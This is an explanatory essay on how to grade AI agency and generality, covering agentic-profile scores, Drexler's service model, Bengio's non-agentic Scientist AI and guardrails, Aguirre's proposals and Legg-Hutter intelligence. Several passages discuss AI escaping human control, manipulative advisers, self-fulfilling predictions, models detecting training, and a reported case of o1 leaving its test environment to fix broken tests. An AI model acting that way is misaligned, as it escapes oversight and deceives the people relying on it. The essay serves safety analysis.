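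Goal complexity is the least familiar of the three. Turning off a light is a simple goal, and choosing the right interest rate for a national economy is a very complex one. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest several signs of complexity, including the number of steps, the number of conflicting aims and the conditions the system must respect. One possible measure is how long the work takes people, which is the idea behind METR's time horizons. A complex goal needn't be broad. A system that managed all the world's air traffic would have an extremely complex goal in a single field, whereas a simple household assistant might do easy jobs in many areas, as 凤凰网 explains.

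The generality scale has no fixed standard of performance, unlike the grid in Levels of AGI. It is also coarse around the middle, where a system that works in three unrelated domains gets the same score, 3, as one that covers almost half of human thought.

### How the efficacy matrix works

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use *efficacy* to mean a system's ability to perceive and change its environment, which is close to environmental influence. They score it by combining two judgements.

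The first is how much the system can change its environment. It may only observe, or its impact may be minor (local and temporary), intermediate (substantial and lasting) or comprehensive (approaching full control).

The other judgement is about the type of environment. In a *simulated* environment, such as a computer game, someone can often reset everything. In a *mediated* environment, the system affects the real world only through people who interpret its output and act on it. In a *physical* environment, the system acts directly on material things, and some of the effects may be permanent.

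| Impact | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minor | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Below the first row, the score is a simple sum. If $i$ is 1, 2 or 3 for minor, intermediate or comprehensive impact, and $e$ is 0, 1 or 2 for a simulated, mediated or physical environment, then

$$E = i + e$$

Suppose two medical systems both have intermediate impact. One suggests diagnoses to a doctor, so its environment is mediated and it scores 3. The other treats patients itself through connected devices and scores 4. Adding the scores also makes complete control of a simulated world equivalent to a minor impact on the physical one. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer the matrix only as a rough guide and say the weights may need adjusting.

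A more serious problem is that much of what agents now do fits none of the three columns. An agent that makes a bank transfer isn't in a simulation, needs no human intermediary and moves no physical object. Knight Capital's trading program is hard to place for the same reason. It nearly destroyed the company in 45 minutes, but if its environment counts as mediated and its impact as intermediate, it scores 3, no more than Claude 3.5 with a web browser.

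For the impact half of the score, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest a possible measure called *empowerment*, which comes from a 2005 paper by Klyubin and colleagues. In its usual form it is

$$\max_{p(a)} I(A; S')$$

where $A$ is the system's action, $S'$ is what it senses afterwards and $I$ is the information, in bits, that one gives about the other. The maximum is over all the ways the system could choose its actions. For example, a robot that can step in four directions, and can tell the four destinations apart, has an empowerment of $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. In a corner, two of its steps leave it where it was, so only three outcomes are distinct and the figure falls to about 1.6.

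However, empowerment measures control even when that control is trivial. A Go program with 200 legal moves, each leading to a different board, has about 7.6 bits of empowerment, far more than the robot. Without the environment half of the matrix, the Go program would count as more influential than a machine that could knock someone over.

### The four profiles

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call a set of four scores an "agentic profile".

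| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

ChatGPT-3.5 gets 2 for autonomy because a person has to start each task and check the answer. Claude with tools gets 3 because it can carry out long series of actions without direct supervision. The Waymo car gets 4 for efficacy because it physically affects traffic and passengers in ways that are hard or impossible to reverse. It also gets 4 for goal complexity because it has to balance safety, speed and comfort while planning a route and obeying traffic law.

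If generality, autonomy and influence rose together, the correlations between their columns would be positive and close to 1. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't calculate any, so the figures here are an illustration based on their table and not a finding of theirs. The usual formula is

$$r = \frac{\sum (x-\bar{x})(y-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x-\bar{x})^2 \,\sum (y-\bar{y})^2}}$$

where $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the averages. Average generality is 2.25 and average autonomy is 3. For AlphaGo and Claude, autonomy equals the average, so they add nothing to the top line. ChatGPT-3.5 contributes $0.75 \times (-1)$ and Waymo contributes $-0.25 \times 1$, which makes $-1$ in total. Dividing by $\sqrt{2.75 \times 2}$ gives about −0.43. The other two correlations work the same way:

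- generality with autonomy: about −0.43
- generality with efficacy: about +0.40
- autonomy with efficacy: about +0.63

In this small table, the more general systems tend to be slightly less autonomous and slightly more influential, and influence is more closely related to autonomy than to generality.

We can't infer much from this about AI systems in general. With four cases and two unrelated, normally distributed quantities, every value of $r$ from −1 to +1 is equally likely, so chance alone would produce a correlation at least as far from zero as −0.43 about 57 per cent of the time. The scores are also ordinal, which means they give an order but the steps between them may not be equal. Calculating $r$ treats a move from 1 to 2 in autonomy as the same size as a move from 3 to 4, and nobody knows whether it is.

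Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also chose the four systems to illustrate different profiles, and this choice strongly affects the correlations. Without AlphaGo, the correlation between generality and efficacy changes from +0.40 to −0.87. Adding a personal agent that scored 4 for both generality and autonomy would change the correlation between those two from −0.43 to about +0.10. Changing a single debatable score can have as large an effect. AlphaGo automates one task, choosing moves, while people handle everything else around the game, which seems close to level 1 on the autonomy scale. If it scored 1 instead of 3, the correlation between generality and autonomy would be +0.40.

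Four systems are still enough to refute the strict rule that a more general system is *always* at least as autonomous as a less general one. One counterexample would be enough, and the table has three: ChatGPT-3.5 is more general but less autonomous than AlphaGo, and both language models are more general but less autonomous than Waymo. The comparison between ChatGPT-3.5 and Waymo doesn't depend on the exact scores, because any sensible scale would rate a car that crosses a city without a driver as more autonomous than a chatbot that waits for each message.

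The four systems do not refute the claim that autonomy *tends* to grow with generality. Testing it would require many more systems, selected by a rule, such as including every agent above a certain number of users, rather than for how well they illustrate a point.

### From ChatGPT-3.5 to Claude with tools

The most informative comparison in the table is between the two language models, ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude. Both score 3 for generality, but Claude scores one level higher on autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity. This fits the account that developers make a chatbot autonomous largely by building a scaffold around it.

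Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe several ways a system's profile can change even if the underlying model stays the same. Tools let the system act outside the conversation. Access to outside knowledge can raise goal complexity, because the system no longer depends only on what it learned in training. Better reasoning may raise both autonomy and goal complexity, and memory lets the system pursue a goal for longer. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't suggest that any of these changes makes a system more general.

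One could dispute that, because a chatbot that can't look anything up will fail at any task that depends on today's news, and with a browser it may succeed. If generality is the range of tasks on which a system reaches some standard, the browser has increased it. But Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade generality by broad domains of thought, so this kind of improvement leaves the score at 3.

The pair isn't a controlled experiment either, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a newer model from a different company. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel credit its higher goal complexity to stronger reasoning. Scoring Claude with and without its tools would have separated the effect of the tools from that of the better model. The comparison shows that autonomy and efficacy can rise noticeably while generality stays the same, at least on a coarse scale, but it can't show how much of the rise came from the scaffold.

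Changes like these also make a profile outdated. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel ask when an agent that has gained new tools becomes a different agent, and they recommend reassessing agents regularly for each use. The scores in their table are for specific versions of the products.

### Learning and reach

The continuum is supposed to include adaptability, but none of the four scales measures it. AlphaGo's parameters didn't change during a match, whereas some agents keep notes and use them weeks later. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would record the notes under goal complexity, if at all, so we can't use their ratings to test whether broader systems adapt better.

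The scores also barely reflect how many people a system reaches. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write that building agents into services with hundreds of millions of users leads to "dramatic spikes in efficacy". But their matrix doesn't count users, so ChatGPT-3.5 would score 2 whether it advised one person or a whole country. They acknowledge in a note that scale, speed and reversibility might be worth adding.

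Because of this omission, Waymo's higher efficacy score (4, against 2 for ChatGPT-3.5) is weaker evidence than it seems against the claim that influence grows with generality. A car can do more direct physical harm than a chatbot, but if influence means total effect on the world, a chatbot that changes what millions of people write, study and buy could easily have more of it than a taxi. A better counterexample would be a language model on one person's laptop with no internet connection, which is far more general than Knight's trading program but has far less influence.

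### Other ways to grade agency

Two groups of researchers had already argued in 2023 that being an agent is a matter of degree. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, named four characteristics that increase a system's agency, especially in combination:

- *underspecification*, or how far the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to do it
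- *directness of impact*, or how far its actions affect the world without a person in between
- *goal-directedness*, or how far it behaves as though designed to achieve a measurable objective
- *long-term planning*, or how far its decisions depend on one another over time

Their example is a literature review. Someone using a search engine has to think of queries, choose papers, read them and write up the results, whereas a more agentic system would need only the topic.

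Chan and colleagues' list doesn't include generality or a separate entry for autonomy. They say autonomy corresponds most closely to directness of impact but overlaps with the other three entries. More direct impact therefore means more autonomy and more influence, so their scheme can't be used to tell whether one leads to the other. They do separate autonomy from agency, arguing that many factory robots are highly autonomous but have no agency because they work strictly inside the factory and affect only the product. In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's matrix, the same robot would score at least 3 for efficacy, as high as Claude with tools, because it moves physical objects. Chan and colleagues seem closer to the ordinary idea of influence, since a welding robot that affects only car doors isn't very influential.

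The other group, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI, define "agenticness" in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* as how well a system can pursue complex goals in complex environments, adapting as it goes, with little direct supervision. They divide it into goal complexity, environmental complexity, adaptability and independent execution. Unlike Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, they treat adaptability as a separate component, measured by how well a system copes with new or unexpected circumstances. For example, a human customer-service worker can deal with a request that no one has made before, but a rule-based program can't.

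Shavit and colleagues say that agenticness is conceptually distinct from generality, although greater generality may "unlock" a system's ability to act as an agent. This is the enabling reading, and Morris and colleagues use the same word. But the components of agenticness that Shavit and colleagues define overlap with generality. Goal complexity includes the range of goals a system could achieve, and an expert at every board game scores higher for environmental complexity than an expert at chess alone. A system that becomes broader therefore becomes more agentic by definition. If a study found that generality and agenticness rise together on these scales, part of the result would come from the scoring.

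*The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) requires an agent, at minimum, to have a measurable and lasting effect on its environment, pursue goals through several steps, and keep track of the state of things between interactions. Basic chatbots don't meet these requirements. If that rules out ChatGPT-3.5, the correlation between generality and autonomy in the remaining three of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's systems is exactly zero, so whether the two appear to rise together can depend on how an agent is defined.

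Bent's scheme then grades systems that pass on environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal complexity and temporal coherence (roughly, whether a system stays consistent over time). It has a scale for adaptability but none for generality, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scheme has one for generality but none for adaptability. Testing whether more general systems adapt better would require combining the two schemes.

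Lassiter and Bent have since collected tests for each of Bent's dimensions, which could replace some expert judgement with measurement. One, the Tool Dexterity Index, gives an agent 1 point for using a tool in the best way, −1 for misusing one and −0.5 for ignoring a better one, then divides the total by the number of opportunities. An agent that used a tool well seven times, misused one once and ignored a better one twice in ten opportunities would score 0.5. The index measures only skill with tools, which is one part of an agent's influence, but two researchers who applied it to the same agent should get similar results.

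Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, score autonomy separately from capability for a practical reason. They want regulators to sort AI systems into three tiers, with stricter conditions on who may use the higher ones. A system receives a tier for its capability, its autonomy, the field in which people use it, and its purpose and safety record, and the highest of these decides its overall tier:

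$$T = \max(T_{\text{capability}},\, T_{\text{autonomy}},\, T_{\text{domain}},\, T_{\text{usage}})$$

Taking the highest score instead of the average means that weakness on one scale can't cancel out danger on another. A model of middling capability moves towards the top tier if its owner lets it run for long periods with authority over outside actions, because autonomy, as Toh and Jain write, "multiplies the consequence of any single misuse or malfunction". Knight's trading program would belong in the top tier despite having almost no intelligence, since it ran unsupervised in a financial market. However, Toh and Jain's highest level of autonomy is for systems that can acquire resources, create further agents or change how they run. At that level autonomy and influence are no longer separate, because autonomy includes the means of gaining influence.

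Scores in all these schemes also depend on whether they measure what a system can do or what people allow it to do. *Agent-initiated socio-technical reconfiguration*, a 2026 proposal for classifying agents, bases its three levels only on what a system's design makes possible. An agent that could rewrite its own configuration is at Level 3 even if its permissions and behaviour stay at Level 1. Feng and colleagues instead grade the role that a developer has designed for the user, so the same agent could get their lowest score.

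Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define autonomy as a capacity, but their scores partly reflect how people set up the systems' work. They give AlphaGo a lower score partly because staff supervised its matches, and ChatGPT-3.5 a lower score partly because users had to start every task. Either system might have scored higher with the same network if people had organised the work differently.

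## Proposals for general AI without autonomy, and the argument that generality leads to agents

ChatGPT-3.5 was general but not very autonomous, mainly because OpenAI hadn't yet built much around it. Some researchers want to keep general AI from becoming more autonomous. They think the worst dangers come from systems that pursue goals on their own, and that people could have most of the benefits of general AI without such systems. Critics doubt that AI would stay general for long without becoming more autonomous.

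Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described the basic idea in 2011 under the name "tool AI". His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A tool works out which action would be best by some measure and explains the result to a person, while an agent makes the same calculation and carries out the action.

### General ability from many limited services

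In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questions the assumption that a general intelligence has to be a single mind, and proposes Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) as an alternative. *AI Services* defines a service as something that does a particular task, such as translating a contract, and produces a limited result using limited time and resources. This definition excludes running a business indefinitely.

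In CAIS, generality belongs to the whole collection of services, which includes services that develop new ones. Suppose a hospital wants software to read a new kind of scan. One service could prepare training examples, another could train a model, and a third could test it. The hospital's staff would then decide whether to use the model. The collection would gain an ability without any of its services having an open-ended goal.

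The limits apply to the task and not to what the system knows, so Drexler allows for systems with very broad knowledge and very little freedom. A superhuman translator, for example, might need detailed knowledge of engineering, history and science, but it would still only have to return a text.

CAIS includes agents as one kind of product among others, and Waymo's taxis would fit in easily. Drexler denies that a single general agent would offer anything compelling that a collection of services could not. He accepts that services bring risks too, including help for people who want to build dangerous agents. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes a later post in which he wrote that the importance of worries about agents was "assumed, not debated".

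*Updating Drexler's CAIS model* points out that the report neglected foundation models, which developers train once and then adapt to many tasks. The report gave the impression that developers would train a new model from scratch for each job. A translator, a programming assistant and a personal agent may now all use the same model, which makes the limits on each service less secure. A model that can only translate can't do much else even when a safeguard fails, but a service built on a general model stays limited only as long as the surrounding software and the model's training restrict it.

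### A predictor with no goals of its own

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a general system without goals, called Scientist AI. They say agency depends on three things: intelligence, *affordances* (the actions open to a system) and goal-directedness, which means preferring some outcomes to others. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, but a weather model trained only for accuracy is not, because a correct forecast of rain scores the same as a correct forecast of sun.

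Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI needs intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions available to it) to escape human control, so removing any one of them would prevent most dangers of this kind. Engineers of self-driving cars, for example, limit intelligence to one domain. The proposed Scientist AI would keep broad intelligence but remove goal-directedness and limit affordances to answering questions with probabilities.

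The design has two parts. The first, the *world model*, generates theories that could explain the available data. Each theory is a set of statements about causes and effects, in ordinary or formal language. Its weight depends on how simple it is and how well it fits:

$$P(T \mid D) \propto 2^{-L(T)}\, P(D \mid T)$$

Here $D$ is the data, $L(T)$ is the length of theory $T$ in bits, and $P(D \mid T)$ is the probability that $T$ assigns to the data. Each extra bit halves a theory's starting weight, so a theory ten bits longer than its rival must assign the data about a thousand times the probability to end up with equal weight.

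The second part, the *inference machine*, takes a question $X$ and a possible answer $Y$ and returns the probability that $Y$ is right. Ideally it averages over all the theories:

$$P(Y \mid X, D) = \sum_T P(Y \mid X, T)\, P(T \mid D)$$

No computer could list every theory, so a neural network would approximate the sum. It would learn largely from artificial examples that the world model generates, so more computing power could improve it even without more real data.

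The averaging matters most when the system acts as a *guardrail*, a check on what another AI proposes to do. Suppose a guardrail blocks any action with more than a 1 per cent chance of causing serious harm. Under the leading theory, which has 90 per cent of the weight, the chance for a proposed action is 0.1 per cent. Under a rival theory, which has the other 10 per cent, it is 50 per cent. A guardrail that used only the leading theory would allow the action. The weighted average is about 5.1 per cent, so a guardrail that used both theories would block it.

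Scientist AI also treats human writing differently than an ordinary language model does. If a web page claims that a supplement cures colds, a language model learns to produce similar sentences. Scientist AI's world model has to explain why somebody wrote the claim, perhaps because the supplement works or because the writer sells it. Bengio and colleagues hope that this will let the system learn from people's statements without adopting their errors and aims.

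A pure predictor could still acquire something like a goal if its predictions changed the world. An election forecast, for example, may discourage one side's voters. If training rewarded forecasts that came true after publication, the system could learn to make self-fulfilling forecasts. One proposed defence is to ask the system what would happen if it didn't exist or its answer had no effect.

Another defence concerns training. LawZero, the Montreal non-profit that Bengio founded to develop the design, describes a property called *consequence invariance* in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which means that training never rewards the system for the effects of its answers. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), the paper behind that announcement, builds a mathematical safety case on this property. Serious harm would require coordinated dishonesty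 across many separate answers. Training does not encourage this and penalises the inaccurate probabilities it would involve, so under the paper's assumptions training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor.

Such a system would still have influence with either defence in place. Doctors, ministers and investors would act on its answers, and the more trustworthy it was, the more they would rely on it. At most, Scientist AI would separate generality from autonomy, but its influence could still grow with its generality.

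### Avoiding one combination of properties

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, is less concerned with any single property than with three of them together. The executive summary of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* defines AGI as the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He proposes that governments stop anyone from combining all three at or above the level of top human experts.

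His examples of the safest systems have only one of the properties. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous, a small language model is general, and AlphaGo is highly capable. Systems with two of them are more useful and riskier. Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future* would still allow many such systems, including general systems that answer questions but take no action. It would also allow systems made of several parts that are broad and capable together, as long as no part comes close to AGI and people can monitor how the parts interact.

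Aguirre calls the permitted systems Tool AI and wants numerical guarantees, backed by evidence, that people control them. For example, a company might have to show, by mathematical proof or extensive testing, that its agent would exceed its spending limit less than once in ten million purchases. He concedes that giving up AGI would delay some medical cures, which he considers a real loss.

The boundaries are less clear than the three-part definition suggests. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* includes a table where expert-level general systems have "significant but limited autonomy" and full AGI works autonomously. Autonomy rises with ability in the table partly because of how Aguirre chose the categories. A superhuman version of Scientist AI, which would know more than any expert but only answer questions, doesn't clearly fit any row.

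### Users pay for finished work

The best-known case against separating generality from autonomy is the essayist Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which is mostly about what people want from AI and what makes AI work better. Drivers, for instance, would rather arrive without having driven than get excellent directions. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, likewise says that companies build agents because users want them.

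This premise is about profit. It implies that someone who sells only advice will lose customers to someone who sells an agent that does the work, unless the agent is considerably worse. The spread of programming and personal agents by late 2026 supports the premise.

Drexler can accept all of this, because a service can deliver finished work. A self-driving taxi, for example, gives passengers what Gwern says they want, and it is a narrow system. Demand for results is a reason to automate each task fully, but it doesn't by itself justify building one agent that can take on any task.

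That reply is valid but gives too little weight to convenience. A customer who wants help with bills, travel and email would probably prefer one assistant to a separate service for each. Some customers also can't say in advance which service they need. For example, someone who wants an AI to make money by any legal means it can find is asking for the open-ended agent that CAIS leaves out.

### Choosing what to do helps a system learn

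Gwern's second argument is that agents will be more intelligent as well as more useful, partly because they can choose the data they learn from. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the temperature at which a compound breaks down, to within a thousandth of the possible range. If it tests temperatures at random, it will need roughly a thousand tests. If it uses each result to choose the next temperature, halving the remaining range every time, it will need only ten, because $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. In some simple problems, choosing the data reduces the number of examples needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ from the order of $1/\varepsilon$ to the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

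The advantage can be even larger when success is rare. A robot arm moving at random would almost never pick up a cup, so a system that learned only from a record of those movements would have almost no successes to learn from. An agent can try a movement, see that it came close, and try something similar. Self-play gave AlphaGo the same advantage.

Gwern adds what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always choose to only answer questions. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful. It also covers only performance, and an agent that could behave as a tool might not do so.

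The premise is about how capable each kind of system can become. Even if it is right, it doesn't follow that the more capable kind has to act in the outside world. Many of Gwern's examples are choices inside a computer, such as which images to study next or how large a network to build. AlphaGo Zero chose every move in millions of training games without gaining any power outside them. Language models acquired much of their breadth from fixed collections of text.

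Bengio and colleagues argue that even real experiments don't require an agent to plan them. A predictor can estimate how much each possible experiment would reduce uncertainty. A standard measure is

$$G(e) = H(T \mid D) - \mathbb{E}_{o}\big[H(T \mid D, e, o)\big]$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty about which theory is right, $e$ is an experiment and $o$ is its result. In the temperature example, testing the midpoint has the highest $G$ if every value is equally likely at first. The system could report this and a technician could run the test.

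So the laboratory can gain the information without autonomy, at least in principle, but more slowly, because the technician has to run the ten tests in order and report each result. For problems that need millions of trials, such as learning to control a robot arm, this would be hopelessly slow without a good simulation. Nobody can supply the rules for most of science or business, and Bengio and colleagues note that learning from a model of the world has worked best in games and simulations, where programmers can supply them.

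### A good planner is nearly an agent

A system with broad abilities will be able to plan, because planning is one of people's mental abilities. The tool AI that Karnofsky describes has already found the best action, so turning it into an agent only requires replacing "display the answer" with "carry it out".

*Tools want to become agents* gives a more surprising version of the argument. If someone asks a tool AI for the best way to achieve a goal with the resources they control, those resources include the AI itself. The AI may be far more effective than anything else they own, so the best plan may be to let it act as an agent. The tool could recommend this without any desire for freedom, simply by estimating accurately what would work.

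These are again arguments about what could happen, and they combine two claims that need different replies. One is that a question-answerer might become an agent without anyone intending it. *If Anyone Builds It* says that AIs tend to act more like agents as developers train them to be more effective, and cites OpenAI's o1 model, which escaped its test environment to fix broken tests. The other claim is that people might deliberately build an agent around a question-answerer.

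Consequence invariance is a reply to the first claim. Developers trained o1 to succeed at tasks, whereas Scientist AI would never receive a reward for making anything happen. This is a real difference, but only experiments can settle whether a large network trained this way would stay free of goals. Drexler similarly argues that an AI adviser rewarded for its clients' results may learn to manipulate their decisions, while one rewarded for predicting what will follow from each option gains nothing by steering the client towards any of them. He adds that competition may still favour systems whose advice is perversely appealing.

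On the second claim, Bengio and colleagues agree with their critics. They describe how a user could ask Scientist AI what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carry out the answer with external software, report what happened and ask again. The software would supply the goal and the memory that the predictor lacks, much as a scaffold turns a language model into an agent. They propose using another copy of Scientist AI to block dangerous questions and answers, restricting access to the system, and regulating its use.

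These remedies could work for a system that one careful organisation runs on its own computers. They would be much weaker if someone stole the model or published its weights, because whoever obtained it could leave out the guardrail. "Non-agentic" therefore describes how LawZero intends to train and set up the predictor, and people could still build agents with it. *LLMs as a planning overhang* goes further and argues that good question-answering planners would accelerate progress once agents arrived, so that progress on tools also increases what later agents will be able to do.

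### Human approval becomes the bottleneck

As AI gets faster, the human part of a process takes up a larger share of the total time. Gwern explains this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If people account for a fraction $h$ of the time a job takes, speeding up everything else can make the job at most $1/h$ times faster. Suppose an AI takes 50 minutes to draft a contract and a lawyer takes 10 minutes to check it. If a better AI needs only 30 seconds, the whole job falls from 60 minutes to 10.5. The lawyer's check is now 95 per cent of that time, so almost any further saving has to come from shortening or removing it.

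Gwern remarks that a high-speed trading firm could not stay profitable with many people between its program and the market, which makes Knight Capital's accident look less strange.

People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. As programs improved, the players left more to them. From around 2007, according to Gwern, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, even misclicks. A person who approves decisions without being able to judge them slows the work down and may not make it safer.

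This premise is also about profit, but critics of separation often treat it as showing that autonomy is inevitable. That conclusion also requires assuming that competitors will always be free to remove the human check. Gwern grants that regulation or fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, and claims only that the pressure to adopt them will always exist. *LLMs as a planning overhang* predicts that people will build agents anyway, because machine-learning researchers love making things. This may well be right, but it is a guess about how people will behave and doesn't follow from generality.

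Drexler replies that oversight doesn't have to mean approving every step. He distinguishes taking part in AI research from guiding or monitoring it, and argues that people can guide and monitor it without slowing it down. He also sees little competitive pressure to hand strategic decisions to AI. A trading firm can't approve a million orders by hand, but its directors can easily take an afternoon to decide whether to enter a market.

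Bengio and colleagues would replace much of the human checking with their guardrail, which could assess actions at a computer's speed. This would address the bottleneck, but an agent that can act once a machine has approved its plan has more autonomy than one that must wait for a person. One of the main uses of non-agentic AI would therefore be to make it safer to give other systems more autonomy.

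Aguirre relies on law instead. The Keep the Future Human summary compares AGI with weapons of mass destruction and the bioengineering of humans, both of which governments have restricted despite their attractions. It proposes strict liability for harm from systems that combine all three properties, lighter treatment for more limited ones, and hard caps on the computing power used to train and run AI. Only a few companies make the specialised chips, so he thinks governments could enforce the caps.

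The caps would limit a model's capability much more than its autonomy. Once a general model exists, letting it act without approval may take little more than a change of settings. Liability fits the problem better because it gives companies a reason to keep approval steps that would otherwise only cost them money. It is uncertain whether governments will agree on any of this, and Bengio and colleagues also think only global coordination can end the race to build more powerful agents. But if the outcome depends on such agreements, it isn't inevitable.

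### What exists by late 2026

Nobody has built a comprehensive set of AI services with the limits Drexler describes. Aguirre's guarantees are also mostly a plan. *Keep the Future Human* says that engineers can prove simple properties of quite short programs, and Aguirre hopes that AI will help extend such proofs to complex software.

More work has gone into Scientist AI than into the other proposals. Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, and it plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027 (Be Giant, *How to keep AI in check?*). Scientist AI will first serve as a guardrail for agents such as Anthropic's and Google's. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chipmaker Nvidia had donated computing resources to train and evaluate the core components at scale.

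The published evidence is still mainly theoretical. The safety case covers only the danger that the predictor develops hidden goals, not misuse or unintentional mistakes, and LawZero proposes experiments to test its assumptions. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that researchers had tried their methods for generating theories only on short theories in particular fields. One experiment listed on LawZero's research page found that ordinary language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters can detect when someone disturbs their internal activity. This may matter for safety, because a model might be able to detect when it is in training, but the experiment doesn't show that a large Scientist AI would work.

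An autonomous system with a similar name is further along. Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) describes an agent that goes through the whole research process, from choosing an idea to writing the paper. One of its manuscripts passed peer review at a machine-learning workshop in 2025, and *Nature* published the research behind it in March 2026. This fits the view that developers will build an agent first when agentic and non-agentic systems both seem possible. It doesn't prove that science needs agents, since the standard for a workshop is fairly low and nobody has compared the two approaches on the same problems.

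LawZero also plans to go beyond prediction. Its July announcement describes agentic extensions of Scientist AI as a current research direction. In these larger systems, separate software that people can inspect would handle actions such as searches and tool use, and a guardrail would withhold any answer it classified as too risky.

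## Two attempts to put generality on a single scale, and the objection that no such scale exists

Testing whether autonomy rises with generality requires a way to measure generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel graded it by judgement in six steps, and the Levels of AGI chart has only two columns for it. Two other projects express it as a single number. One uses a mathematical definition that covers every conceivable machine, and the other adapts the tests psychologists use on people. Both results depend heavily on the weight given to each ability.

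### A sum over every possible environment

The first attempt was *Universal Intelligence* (2007), in which Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter condensed many informal definitions of intelligence into one: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then expressed each part of that definition mathematically.

An agent and an environment take turns, with the environment sending an observation and a reward and the agent responding with an action. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins each round and the agent guesses how many will land heads. The observation is how the coins landed, and the agent gets a reward if it was right. Always guessing one head is best if the coins are fair, but an intelligent agent would notice if they were biased and change its guess. The agent learns its goal from the reward, much as a dog learns from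 treats, so the test also works for machines that don't understand language.

The agent's universal intelligence is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

The symbols mean the following:

- $\pi$ is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- $\mu$ is one environment, which gives the probability of each observation and reward after any history.
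- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$.
- $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of that environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
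- $\Upsilon$, the Greek letter upsilon, is the final score, between 0 and 1.

Legg and Hutter needed unequal weights because there are infinitely many environments, and equal positive weights would add up to infinity. They gave simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. A complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but that answer would be wrong on an IQ test. An agent that looks for simple patterns first will tend to do well on a measure weighted this way.

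On this scale, Deep Blue gets a very low score. It earns a high reward at chess, but chess has a small weight because it is complicated, and Deep Blue fails almost everywhere else. Legg and Hutter compare it with a very basic learning program that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward after which observations, and usually picks the best action. That program would play chess terribly but would score higher than Deep Blue, because it could exploit simple patterns in a huge number of environments.

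The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run. It considers every environment it might be in and gives simpler ones more weight. Legg and Hutter thought a human might not score very high compared with some learning programs, because our brains are specialised for our own senses. The scale therefore has no mark for human level and can't be used to determine where AGI begins.

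### How the weights pick the winner

The score depends heavily on how the environments are weighted. Suppose, for example, that there are only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits, so their weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. A specialist gets the full reward in the simplest environment and nothing in the others, while a generalist does reasonably well in all three.

| System | Rewards in the three environments | Score with weights 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | Score with weights 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 |
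|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Generalist | 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.6 |

With the original weights, the specialist scores higher than the generalist, even though it is useless in two of the three environments. The formula doesn't penalise narrowness itself. Deep Blue scores badly because its one skill is in a complex environment, but a system skilled only in the simplest environment could outscore a generalist. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) makes the similar objection that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on its performance in the few below that level.

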